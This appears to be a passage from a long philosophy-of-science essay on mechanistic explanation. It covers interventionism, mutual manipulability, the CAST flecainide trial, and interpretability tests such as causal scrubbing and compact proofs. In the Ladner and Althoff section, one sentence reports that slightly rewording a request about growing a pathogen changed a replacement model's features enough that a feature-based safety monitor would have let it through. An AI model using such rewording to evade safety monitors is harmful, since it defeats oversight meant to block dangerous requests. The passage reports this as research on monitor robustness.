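Many philosophers of mechanism think there is more to causation than the fact that manipulating one thing changes another. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, hold that a productive process connects a cause to its effect, and that successful manipulation is only evidence of it. They mention an objection that Wesley Salmon raised against defining causes by probabilities. When a shot bounces off the referee's head and goes in, the bounce may have made the goal less likely, yet it is part of how the goal came about.

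This example is less of a problem for Woodward's definition than for the theories Salmon was attacking. Given the exact line of the shot, moving the referee's head would have sent the ball somewhere else, so the bounce made a difference to that goal.

Inhibition is also a problem for accounts of production. In the pyloric rhythm of crabs, the pacemaker's silence lets other cells fire, but it doesn't obviously pass anything on to them. An account strict enough to exclude this step leaves out something physiologists would put in their explanation, but if the account is loose enough to include it, it is hard to say how production differs from dependence. Craver and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and hope that further work will solve it.

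The organisation of a mechanism's parts is a weaker reason than it first seems for believing that the gap is one of kind. The distance between two nerve cells is part of how a synapse works, but an interventionist can treat that distance as a variable. The order and timing of activities can also be treated as variables, provided the investigator thinks to include them.

### Where the variables come from

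That proviso leads to a more serious problem for the interventionist, because an intervention changes a variable that somebody has already chosen. Advising the interventionist to use finer variables doesn't help much without specifying which ones. In the three-unit network with the dormant unit, one description used the units h₁ and h₂ and another used their sum and difference. Both correctly predict the result of every possible intervention, so further interventions can't show which description names the real parts.

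Neural networks are a good test of the interventionist's view, because researchers can intervene on any part of a network and still not know what algorithm it runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the variables that would make a network's computation understandable usually aren't single units or weights, so researchers have to propose them, much as physicists proposed subatomic particles. If the gap were just a shortage of measurable dependencies, it should have closed in neural networks first.

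This doesn't show that production is what's missing, though, because researchers already know how a unit multiplies a number by a weight. They lack a shorter description, in the right terms, that they could use to predict how the network will handle new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason, but they add that compression isn't sufficient. For example, a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

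They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. "The total passes through 21" is a prediction about an intermediate value, and it would be false of the table machine. But testing such a prediction in a real network requires deciding which activations count as the total, and someone with enough freedom in that choice can make almost any algorithm fit.

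The gap looks like one of degree for the calculators, and probably for most of the cases from neuroscience and epidemiology. Some experiment would distinguish between the remaining explanations, even if nobody can perform it yet. Choosing variables is a different kind of problem, because researchers have to bring in other considerations, such as physical boundaries between parts, simplicity, or whether the same variables still work on unfamiliar cases.

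### Changing the part and changing the whole

A narrower question is which parts belong to a mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for this called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the activity.

Craver and colleagues illustrate this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone touches its head. Removing a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML can stop the worm from reversing. An experimenter can also start with the behavior, touching the head and recording the neuron firing as the worm reverses.

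Requiring that a part and a behaviour each change when the other is changed can exclude activities that merely accompany the behaviour. Blood flow to parts of the brain rises while people perform mental tasks. But Craver argued in 2007 that preventing the rise wouldn't stop people from performing the tasks, so the change in blood flow isn't part of the mechanism.

Baumgartner and Gebharter object that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The movement consists of cells releasing potassium ions, losing pressure and collapsing, so it can't change unless something in the cells changes too. To count as an intervention on the movement under Woodward's definition, the touch must affect the cells only by way of the movement. That is impossible if the movement is made up of what the cells do, since a whole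 doesn't cause its own parts. The touch has to count as a common cause of the movement and the changes in the cells, and the definition rules out common causes. If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a working part, then no mechanism has working parts.

Loosening the definition to allow such manipulations avoids this absurd result, but Baumgartner and Gebharter show that two different models then imply the same correlations. In one, the cells' activities make up the movement. In the other, every manipulation affects both the cells and the movement, which have no further connection. These models come closer than the calculators to being rivals that interventions can't separate.

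They suggest continuing to look for a way to move the leaves without affecting the cells. If every cause of the movement also affects some cell, the best explanation is that the cells' activities make up the movement. The other model would not explain the repeated failures. This conclusion is never certain, because the next experiment might find an exception, but evidence about the part–whole relation can still accumulate.

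### The revised test

Craver and colleagues respond by redescribing the experiments. They treat the behaviour as a process with a beginning and an end, such as the touch and the worm's backward movement. To "change the whole" is then just to start the process, which raises no special difficulty. The revised test has four conditions:

- When an experimenter starts the process but inhibits the part, the end result changes or fails to occur.
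- Stimulating the part produces the end result.
- When an experimenter starts the process and the end result occurs, the part is active.
- The part's activity in the stimulation and inhibition experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as its activity when the process runs normally.

The matching condition excludes cases like this one. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the neuron, but brushing the head never kills the neuron because brushing never raises the firing rate that far. The patch that switched on the dormant unit had a similar fault.

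A part that meets all four conditions lies causally between the mechanism's beginning and end, and Craver and colleagues argue that this is what makes it part of the mechanism. They offer the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a part can fail it and still belong. For example, removing one of a person's two kidneys may change nothing, because the other takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, also fails the test, because nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

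The calculator's memory chip would pass this test in both machines. Typing 7 × 8 activates the chip, removing it prevents the answer, and sending the display the chip's usual value produces 56 without anyone pressing a key. So even this demanding test shows only that the chip is part of the mechanism, not whether it holds a table or a running total. Craver and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but someone who hears that a part has met "the criterion for a mechanism" might easily assume that the test shows how the part works.

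Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revised test doesn't reliably show even that a part lies on the route. Suppose that a system can be in any of three background conditions. A unit R always follows the input, while the behaviour of another unit, N, depends on the condition:

| Condition | When N is on | When the output occurs |
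|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When R and N are both on |
| 2 | Never, unless someone stimulates it | When N is on |
| 3 | When the input is on | When R is on |

Inhibiting N stops the output in condition 1, and stimulating N produces it in condition 2. In condition 3, turning on the input turns on both N and the output. N is either on or off throughout, so the matching condition also holds. N therefore passes, although the input never affects the output through it. N does not respond to the input in conditions 1 and 2, and the output does not depend on N in condition 3.

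Running all the experiments under the same condition would expose this case, because N fails one experiment in each condition. In condition 1, for example, stimulating N without the input produces nothing because R is off. Baumgartner and Casini recommend checking more directly by keeping the background stable, blocking the route through R and seeing whether the input can still affect the output. Their example matters in practice because researchers often combine a lesion from one study with a recording from another, and the animals or prompts may differ in ways that nobody has noticed.

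They also complain that the revision gives up two aims of the original, because it can't show that something isn't a part and it turns the part–whole relation into ordinary causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) agrees that the relation has become causal mediation but sees this as no great loss, since the explanatory power of such research comes from investigating complex causal structures. If that is right, the part–whole relation adds no separate gap of kind, and showing that a neuron belongs to the mechanism becomes the same sort of problem as showing that a blood marker mediates a drug's effect.

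### Two kinds of evidence in medicine

So far the question has been whether difference-making is enough to establish a mechanism. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, ask whether it is enough to establish a cause. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them.

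The thesis is attractive because neither kind of evidence is enough alone. A correlation between a drug and recovery may come from confounding, and evidence of a mechanism makes that less likely. But even with evidence of a mechanism, the body may compensate for the drug's effect, or the drug may have a second effect that cancels it.

Smoking is an awkward case for a strict version because scientists established that it causes lung cancer before they knew the molecular steps. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) objects more generally that high-quality controlled studies can establish causation without mechanistic reasoning, and that such reasoning is more problematic than its supporters assume. Randomisation deals with confounding whether or not anyone knows how the treatment works.

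A defender can reply that a good trial is evidence that some mechanism exists, because a drug can't prevent deaths without doing something in the body. This defends the thesis but makes it much less interesting. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous here. It could concern what the evidence is about or how researchers obtained it, and it doesn't specify which mechanism they need evidence of or how much they need. Illari supports two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones.

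Scientists with a good enough trial don't also need a mechanism to believe that an association is causal, but when they have only observational data, they can reasonably let what they know about mechanisms decide whether they believe it.

### The CAST trial

Evidence that seems to reveal a mechanism can also mislead. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many patients then have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the reasoning that led doctors to treat the extra beats. They reduce how much blood the heart pumps and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. Flecainide and similar drugs suppress extra beats, so doctors reasoned that these drugs should prevent deaths.

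The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers began it in 1987, after safety data had linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that, of the trial's 1,498 patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour.

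The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). The intervals are wide, but even their lower ends indicate a higher risk of death. In 1992, a second trial, testing another drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of higher mortality.

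Interventions had shown that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Doctors mistakenly assumed that the beats were part of the process leading to death, so that removing them would remove the danger, and that the drugs had no other important effects. These assumptions were plausible, but doctors had no intervention results to support them. By the standards used for protein synthesis, their explanation was a how-possibly account, much like Watson's holes in RNA.

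Sometimes a causal chain fails even though each link is real. Baumgartner and Casini borrow an example in which finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it won't make hair grow. Someone who checked the two links separately would have confirmed both and still wrongly predicted that the drug makes hair grow.

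Howick uses the antiarrhythmic drugs to argue that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence for clinical decisions. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's reply that the usual telling leaves out the drug companies' financial interests. Holman considers the case an instance of massive sponsorship bias, and not sufficient grounds for ranking one kind of evidence above the other. He has a point, since biased research can corrupt either kind. But an honest researcher could have believed that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, and it took a randomised trial to show that these drugs increased deaths.

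### How much depth an aim requires

Pragmatists about explanation would say that the purpose of an explanation matters more than whether the gap is one of kind or of degree. How much an investigator has to know about the steps depends on whether the aim is to predict or control what the mechanism does, repair it, or apply a result to new conditions.

If extra beats accompany a higher risk of death, a doctor can use them to decide which patients to watch more closely, even if the beats themselves are harmless. CAST gave doctors a good reason to stop prescribing flecainide to patients like those in the trial, although it didn't show how the drug had killed anyone. That was enough for control, and evidence of this kind is sometimes enough for repair too. But a company that wants to redesign the drug so that it suppresses extra beats safely needs to know what made the old one dangerous.

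Applying a finding to new cases usually requires the most knowledge of the mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how, after CAST, guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other forms of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, without relevant data. The review reports that researchers have attributed the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and to areas that still lacked blood. Few of the trial's patients had received treatment to restore blood flow; 19% had undergone a catheter procedure to open the arteries, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery.

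If flecainide is dangerous only in hearts with scars or a poor blood supply, some patients may be missing out on a useful drug. If it is dangerous for some other reason, the wider warning may have saved lives. The trial doesn't show which is true, because it didn't include the other patients covered by the warning, and later trials mostly excluded them as a result. The lack of evidence of harm in these patients is therefore not very reassuring.

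The pragmatist is right that no single depth of explanation suits every purpose. But people have to judge in advance whether their purpose involves new conditions, and they can get this wrong. The doctors who prescribed flecainide before CAST thought they knew enough about extra beats to control the risk of death. A guideline committee may think it is applying an old result when it is making a new prediction about hearts unlike those studied.

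## Tests of a complete account: prediction, substitution and reconstruction

A guideline committee that extends a warning to new patients relies on some account of how the drug kills, even if nobody has written it down. Once researchers write down the parts and what each one does, they can test much more than whether a part matters. The least demanding test is to predict new cases. Researchers can also check which internal states are interchangeable, build a working replacement for a part from its description, or derive the system's behaviour from its weights. The more demanding tests can rule out accounts that pass the easier ones, though none rules out every rival.

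### Cases on which accounts disagree

Predicted mistakes are especially useful for separating rival accounts, because any plausible account of a well-trained network will predict mostly right answers.

Suppose a network judges whether the brackets in a string are balanced. One account is that it checks whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets. Another is that it also checks, reading from left to right, that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both accounts predict that the network will accept (()) and reject ))((. They differ on the unbalanced string ())((), which the first account predicts the network will accept and the second predicts it will reject.

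If the network rejects the string, the first account is false. The second is consistent with the result, but so is any other account that predicts a rejection. For example, the network might cancel neighbouring pairs of brackets until nothing cancels, and check whether anything is left. That procedure gives the right answer for every string, so researchers would have to look inside the network to exclude it.

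Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, ask for predictions about changes to the system itself. Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would give it some new behaviour. Their description of the circuit also has to be short, so that they can't just simulate the whole thing and try every change. For example, making the table machine return 57 for 7 × 8, and leaving its other products alone, takes one new entry in one cell. Starting the adding machine's running total at 1 would also give 57, but it would add 1 to every other product too, so an engineer would have to build in a special check for 7 and 8. Anyone who had mistaken one machine for the other would get the repair wrong. (Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general procedure can meet their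 demand for every system, though they meet it themselves for some simple networks.)

Language models provide a very large number of test cases. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to learn what causes it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of such edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. The agents may have used the tools badly, so this doesn't show that the activations contain nothing helpful. But a tool that revealed how a model reaches its answers ought to make it easier to predict what would change them.

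### Swapping states that an account calls equivalent

An account also implies that some internal states are interchangeable. If a component of the bracket checker records only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, then replacing its state on () with its state on (()) should not change the network's output.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a general test. Researchers draw the account as a diagram of intermediate steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then run the network on an input, but replace each part's activations with those from another input, chosen at random from the inputs that, according to the account, produce the same value at that step. Parts that are irrelevant according to the account get activations from any input. If the account is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

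Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers as input. According to the account, part A records whether the first number is above 3, part B records whether the second is, the network combines the two, and the third number doesn't matter. A should record the same thing on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so a researcher can copy A's activations from the second run into the first. B's activations have to come from an input whose second number is above 3, like the 6 in the first input and unlike the 0 in the second. The researcher makes all the permitted swaps at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

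Interchange interventions mostly check that the output changes as the account predicts, whereas causal scrubbing checks that it stays the same when the account implies it should. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to describe both.

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The first of the account's three claims was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks the nesting. The other two claims specified where these heads get their information. Redwood scored the results on a scale where 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance after shuffling the correct answers. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the other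 claims and 84% with the other, and all three together scored 72%.

The more specific account got the lower score because it permits more swaps. An account limited to the claim that the network as a whole turns strings into answers permits no swaps and scores 100%. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how specific the account is.

The method exposed a gap in the popular account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA". In a two-layer language model, the simple version of that account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction should help. Redwood then revised the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. This and two smaller changes raised the figure to 86%.

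Some wrong accounts still pass these tests. If the largest city is also the capital in every country in the test data, no permitted swap can show which of the two properties a component records. An incomplete account can also score too well. Suppose one component applies a rule of thumb and another suppresses its output where the rule doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule gives the right answer, the second component only lowers performance, so an account that omits it may seem to explain more of the performance than it does.

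One of the method's developers later wrote that its results had helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models.

### Building a part from its description

Causal scrubbing reuses the network's own activations, so the network can keep working because of details in them that the account leaves out. If researchers build a replacement from the description alone, it lacks those details.

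InceptionV1, a network that recognises images, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine to form these curve detectors. To test the account, one of them wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network, without copying the original's weights. The resulting curve detectors responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals did, but they performed badly with colours and textures. The account therefore covered how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not what makes the original detectors robust.

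Building a replacement rules out accounts that name the right parts but describe no workable process, or whose process would give different results. It doesn't rule out a different process that gives the same results. An engineer could replace the inside of the adding machine with a multiplication table, and every product up to 12 × 12 would still be correct. The test becomes stricter when researchers replace smaller parts, because each replacement then has to work with the original parts around it.

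### ATP from a bacterium and a cow

Biochemists use a similar test, called reconstitution, in which they take parts out of cells and put them back together. A well-known case concerns ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In the 1950s biochemists knew that mitochondria use energy from food to make ATP, but not how the energy gets from the breakdown of food to the synthesis of ATP. Many expected to find a high-energy chemical that linked the two. In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that protons link them instead. On his account, breaking down food pumps protons across a membrane, and the protons drive ATP synthesis as they flow back.

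Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius tested this in 1974. They made artificial vesicles containing a light-driven proton pump from a salt-loving bacterium and the ATP-making enzyme complex from cow hearts. When they shone light on the vesicles, the pump moved protons across the membrane and the enzyme made ATP.

The bacterium's pump and the cow's enzyme had never worked together before, so the pump was very unlikely to produce a chemical that only mitochondria were thought to need. That left the flow of protons as the only plausible link. This evidence is much stronger than showing that ATP synthesis stops when the membrane leaks protons, because a leak might also disturb a chemical link.

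The experiment did not show how the enzyme uses the protons, because any process that turned a flow of protons into ATP would have given the same result. Paul Boyer proposed that part of the enzyme rotates. In 1997 Hiroyuki Noji and colleagues attached a fluorescent filament to single enzymes and watched it turn as the enzymes ran in reverse and broke ATP down. In 2004 Hiroyasu Itoh and colleagues used magnets to turn the rotating part the other way, and the enzyme made ATP.

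### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers can sometimes derive a neural network's behaviour from its weights. The standard example is addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. When p is 7, 4 + 5 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

One way to do this is to place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each number stands for an angle. Neighbouring numbers are w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°, apart, so 4 stands for 205.7° and 5 for 257.1°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle for 2.

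A network doesn't need to handle the angles themselves. It can store the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combine them with the usual identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 4 and 5, the first line gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97), which is about −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 when c is correct and lower for every other answer.

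A wrong answer next to the right one on the circle still scores quite well, so it helps to add scores from a second circle on which each number stands for twice the angle:

| Answer c | Score from first circle | Score from second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
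| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer now leads by 1.60 instead of 0.38. This matters much more with larger moduli, since modulo 113 the best wrong answer on any one circle scores about 0.998.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and it eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have been relying on a table of the training examples. The transformer used five circles, with w multiplied by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

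Much of Nanda and colleagues' evidence comes directly from the weights. A single matrix turns the activations of the network's 512 MLP neurons into scores for the 113 answers. This matrix consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles, and what remains is less than 0.55% of its size. When they measured how strongly the neurons activate each pattern, the values closely followed the sine or cosine of a + b, as the identities require.

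They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one circle. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formulas' values increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the formulas that correspond to a + b reduced the loss by 77%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they instead removed the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning every answer equal probability.

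These substitutions are a less strict test than the hand-written curve detectors, because Nanda and colleagues took only the form of the formulas from the account and fitted the numbers to the network. The agreement with the weights makes up for much of this weakness. Together, the results rule out that the network uses a lookup table or adds without using the five circles.

A rival algorithm that uses the same circles is harder to exclude. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. Neither probing for the sines and cosines nor ablating the circles would distinguish the two algorithms, since both need the circles.

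The midpoint and angle-addition accounts make different predictions for some pairs of numbers. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so its direction gives only a weak signal. Modulo 7, on the first circle, the midpoint of 0 and 3 is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas the midpoint of 5 and 5 is 1 from it. A network that uses midpoints should therefore be less confident about 0 + 3 than about 5 + 5, at least on that circle, while one that adds angles should be equally confident about both. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, scores that depend only on a + b − c account for 95% of the variation, which fits adding angles much better.

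*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms, and that one-layer networks without attention use far more circles than one-layer transformers. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover all these mechanisms. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also rely on a small number of circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) investigates how training produces the circles. An account of one network therefore has to be checked again on the next, even for a task this simple.

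### Two accounts of combining shuffles

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining things in which every step can be undone. Doing one shuffle of five cards after another is also a group operation. There are 120 such shuffles, and any two done in sequence have the same effect as a single one. Researchers trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the equivalent single shuffle, and soon had two accounts of how the networks do it.

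In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the account of modular addition to combining shuffles. Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle, much as adding two angles gives the angle of the sum. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices and scores each possible answer by how well it matches the product. In support, they found that each neuron's weights are built from the entries of one kind of matrix. But they did not explain how the network does the multiplication.

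*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gives a different account of the same networks. A typical neuron compares two positions, such as the position to which the first shuffle sends the card in position 2 and the position from which the second shuffle sends a card to position 1. If both are position 4, the combined shuffle sends the card in position 2 to position 1, and the neuron does not fire. Otherwise it can fire, which raises the scores of answers that send the card somewhere else. The evidence for this account comes from the weights and a series of interventions.

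Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 such networks and found that both observations about the neurons held for all of them. (This is not the Wu from the dispute about GPT-2's dormant pathways.) But neither account was complete. The second, for example, doesn't explain why a neuron isn't also silent for many pairs of shuffles where it should fire.

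Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines the two. In a typical case, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each shuffle of the cards moves the points onto one another. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, and the neurons' contributions add up to a score that is highest for the right answer.

The combined account also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix far more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle in the earlier research. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the common kind and 10 for the rare kind, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare kind.

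### What a compact proof bounds

To test whether the accounts were complete, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a compact proof, using a method Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The proof guarantees that the network answers correctly on at least a certain share of inputs. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact share, so the method is meant to use the account to reach a good guarantee with less computation.

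The procedure starts by building an idealised network that follows the account exactly. For each pair of shuffles x and y, let m be the least amount by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other. Let e be the most by which the real network's preferences could differ from the idealised ones, given its weights. Then:

guaranteed accuracy = share of pairs (x, y) for which m > e

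If m is 5 and e is 3 for some pair, the real network's margin in favor of the right answer must still be at least 2. If e is 6, the proof guarantees nothing for that pair, although the real network may well get it right.

The account saves time because it implies that if the idealised network gets one pair right, it gets every pair right by the same margin, so checking one pair is enough. A false account can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network it describes would differ too much from the real one, e would be large, and the guaranteed accuracy would fall towards zero.

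All 100 networks were perfectly accurate, but Stander and colleagues' account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every one. The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as checking every pair. Its average guarantee was 50.4%, but very few networks were near that figure, and most had a guarantee of either close to 100% or exactly 0%.

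Wu and colleagues then examined the failed proofs and found 45 networks that didn't fit their account, although all 45 had passed the checks that supported the earlier accounts. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. The earlier interventions had also been too weak a test. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that they knew didn't fit Stander and colleagues' account, the results pointed in the same direction as Stander and colleagues' original results.

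A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an account, because the account may be partly right, or the researchers may have been too pessimistic in calculating e. Stander and colleagues described something real about the neurons, even though their description didn't lead to a useful proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an account. It is reasonable to want a simple account, but not every mechanism is simple. Someone who has checked the adding machine's adder and counter can prove that all its products are right. To prove the same of the table machine, they have to read all 169 cells, even if they understand perfectly how it works. A long proof may therefore mean that the researchers have missed some structure or that there is none to find.

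A good guarantee also does not rule out some rival accounts. It concerns accuracy, so two accounts that lead to the same idealised network get the same guarantee, even if they describe its parts differently. An account of how the network makes mistakes would need a different proof.

More recent work examines how networks develop this structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained on the complete table of combinations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows Stander and colleagues' set-up and adds three harder tasks, such as undoing both shuffles and then repeating them.

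### How far these tests reach in language models

Shuffles of five cards allow only 14,400 inputs and have a complete mathematical theory. Language models have far more possible inputs and no such theory. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude in their survey, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit.

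*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to write compact proofs for a small language model that writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and it describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. In principle, it could automatically supply an account for the proof. The resulting bound is useful for single MLP layers but uninformative for the whole model.

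The difficulty is that errors accumulate. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by up to K, the bound for the next layer is:

new error bound = Kε + error added by that layer

If each layer can at most double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds an error of 1, the bound on the total error grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers. Part of the added error arises because features interact. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of what the full description achieved. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 63%, but it is still not possible to get a useful bound for the whole model.

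Researchers also use substitution in language models, but the test is usually weaker than the one with hand-written curve detectors. They train a replacement, such as a transcoder, that uses interpretable features to imitate an MLP. A successful replacement gives similar outputs to the MLP, but it may compute them differently, because nobody built it from a description of the MLP. It may also stop matching the MLP on inputs unlike its training data.

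Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such replacements in five families of models by swapping one word in a sentence for a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst-affected layer, the overlap ranged from 0.70 down to 0.27, where 1 means identical sets. At 0.27, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen changed the main features from ones about microbial culture to ones about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through.

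Some of this instability may come from the models. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the small rewordings, so a faithful replacement should sometimes change too. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the replacement's output could differ from the original's over a whole range of rewordings:

largest difference between MLP(h) and replacement(h) ≤ δ, for every state h in the range

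In GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers, to the point where the researchers doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Retraining one replacement with this limit in mind reduced δ by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording in the range. They also checked each layer separately, because the method doesn't yet scale to a whole model. Researchers can now guarantee how well a description fits one layer of a small language model, but no account of a whole model has passed a test as strict as the one for shuffles.

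### The fruit fly's sense of direction

Neuroscientists have combined several of these tests on a fruit fly circuit that keeps track of which way the fly is facing.

The theory came first. In the 1990s, theorists suggested how rats might keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons, each standing for one direction. In their model, neighbours on the ring excite each other and inhibit the rest, so activity gathers into a single bump that marks the animal's heading and stays in place when there is nothing to see. A second set of neurons pushes the bump round the ring when the animal turns.

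In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded such a bump in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain. It moved as the fly turned and kept following the turns in darkness, though with some drift. This fitted the theory, but the bump, like unit B, might have been a copy of a signal computed in another area.

Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons at a different point on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. The circuit then maintained the new bump and moved it as it would a natural one. If the ring had only been copying a heading from elsewhere, the bump should have returned to its old position as soon as the light went off.

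In the same year, Jonathan Green and colleagues identified two groups of neurons that shift the bump. One group is active when the fly turns clockwise and the other when it turns anticlockwise, and their connections to the ring are offset in opposite directions. Stimulating these neurons shifted the bump as predicted. When the researchers disrupted the neurons' output, the bump tracked the fly's heading poorly in darkness. In 2021 Brad Hulse and colleagues published a detailed wiring diagram of the region, which showed the kinds of connections the theory requires.

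No single result here would have been enough to show how the mechanism works. The wiring diagram doesn't show what the neurons are doing, and the stimulation experiments don't show which connections carry the effect. But a rival account would have to explain all of these results without assuming a ring that sustains its own activity.

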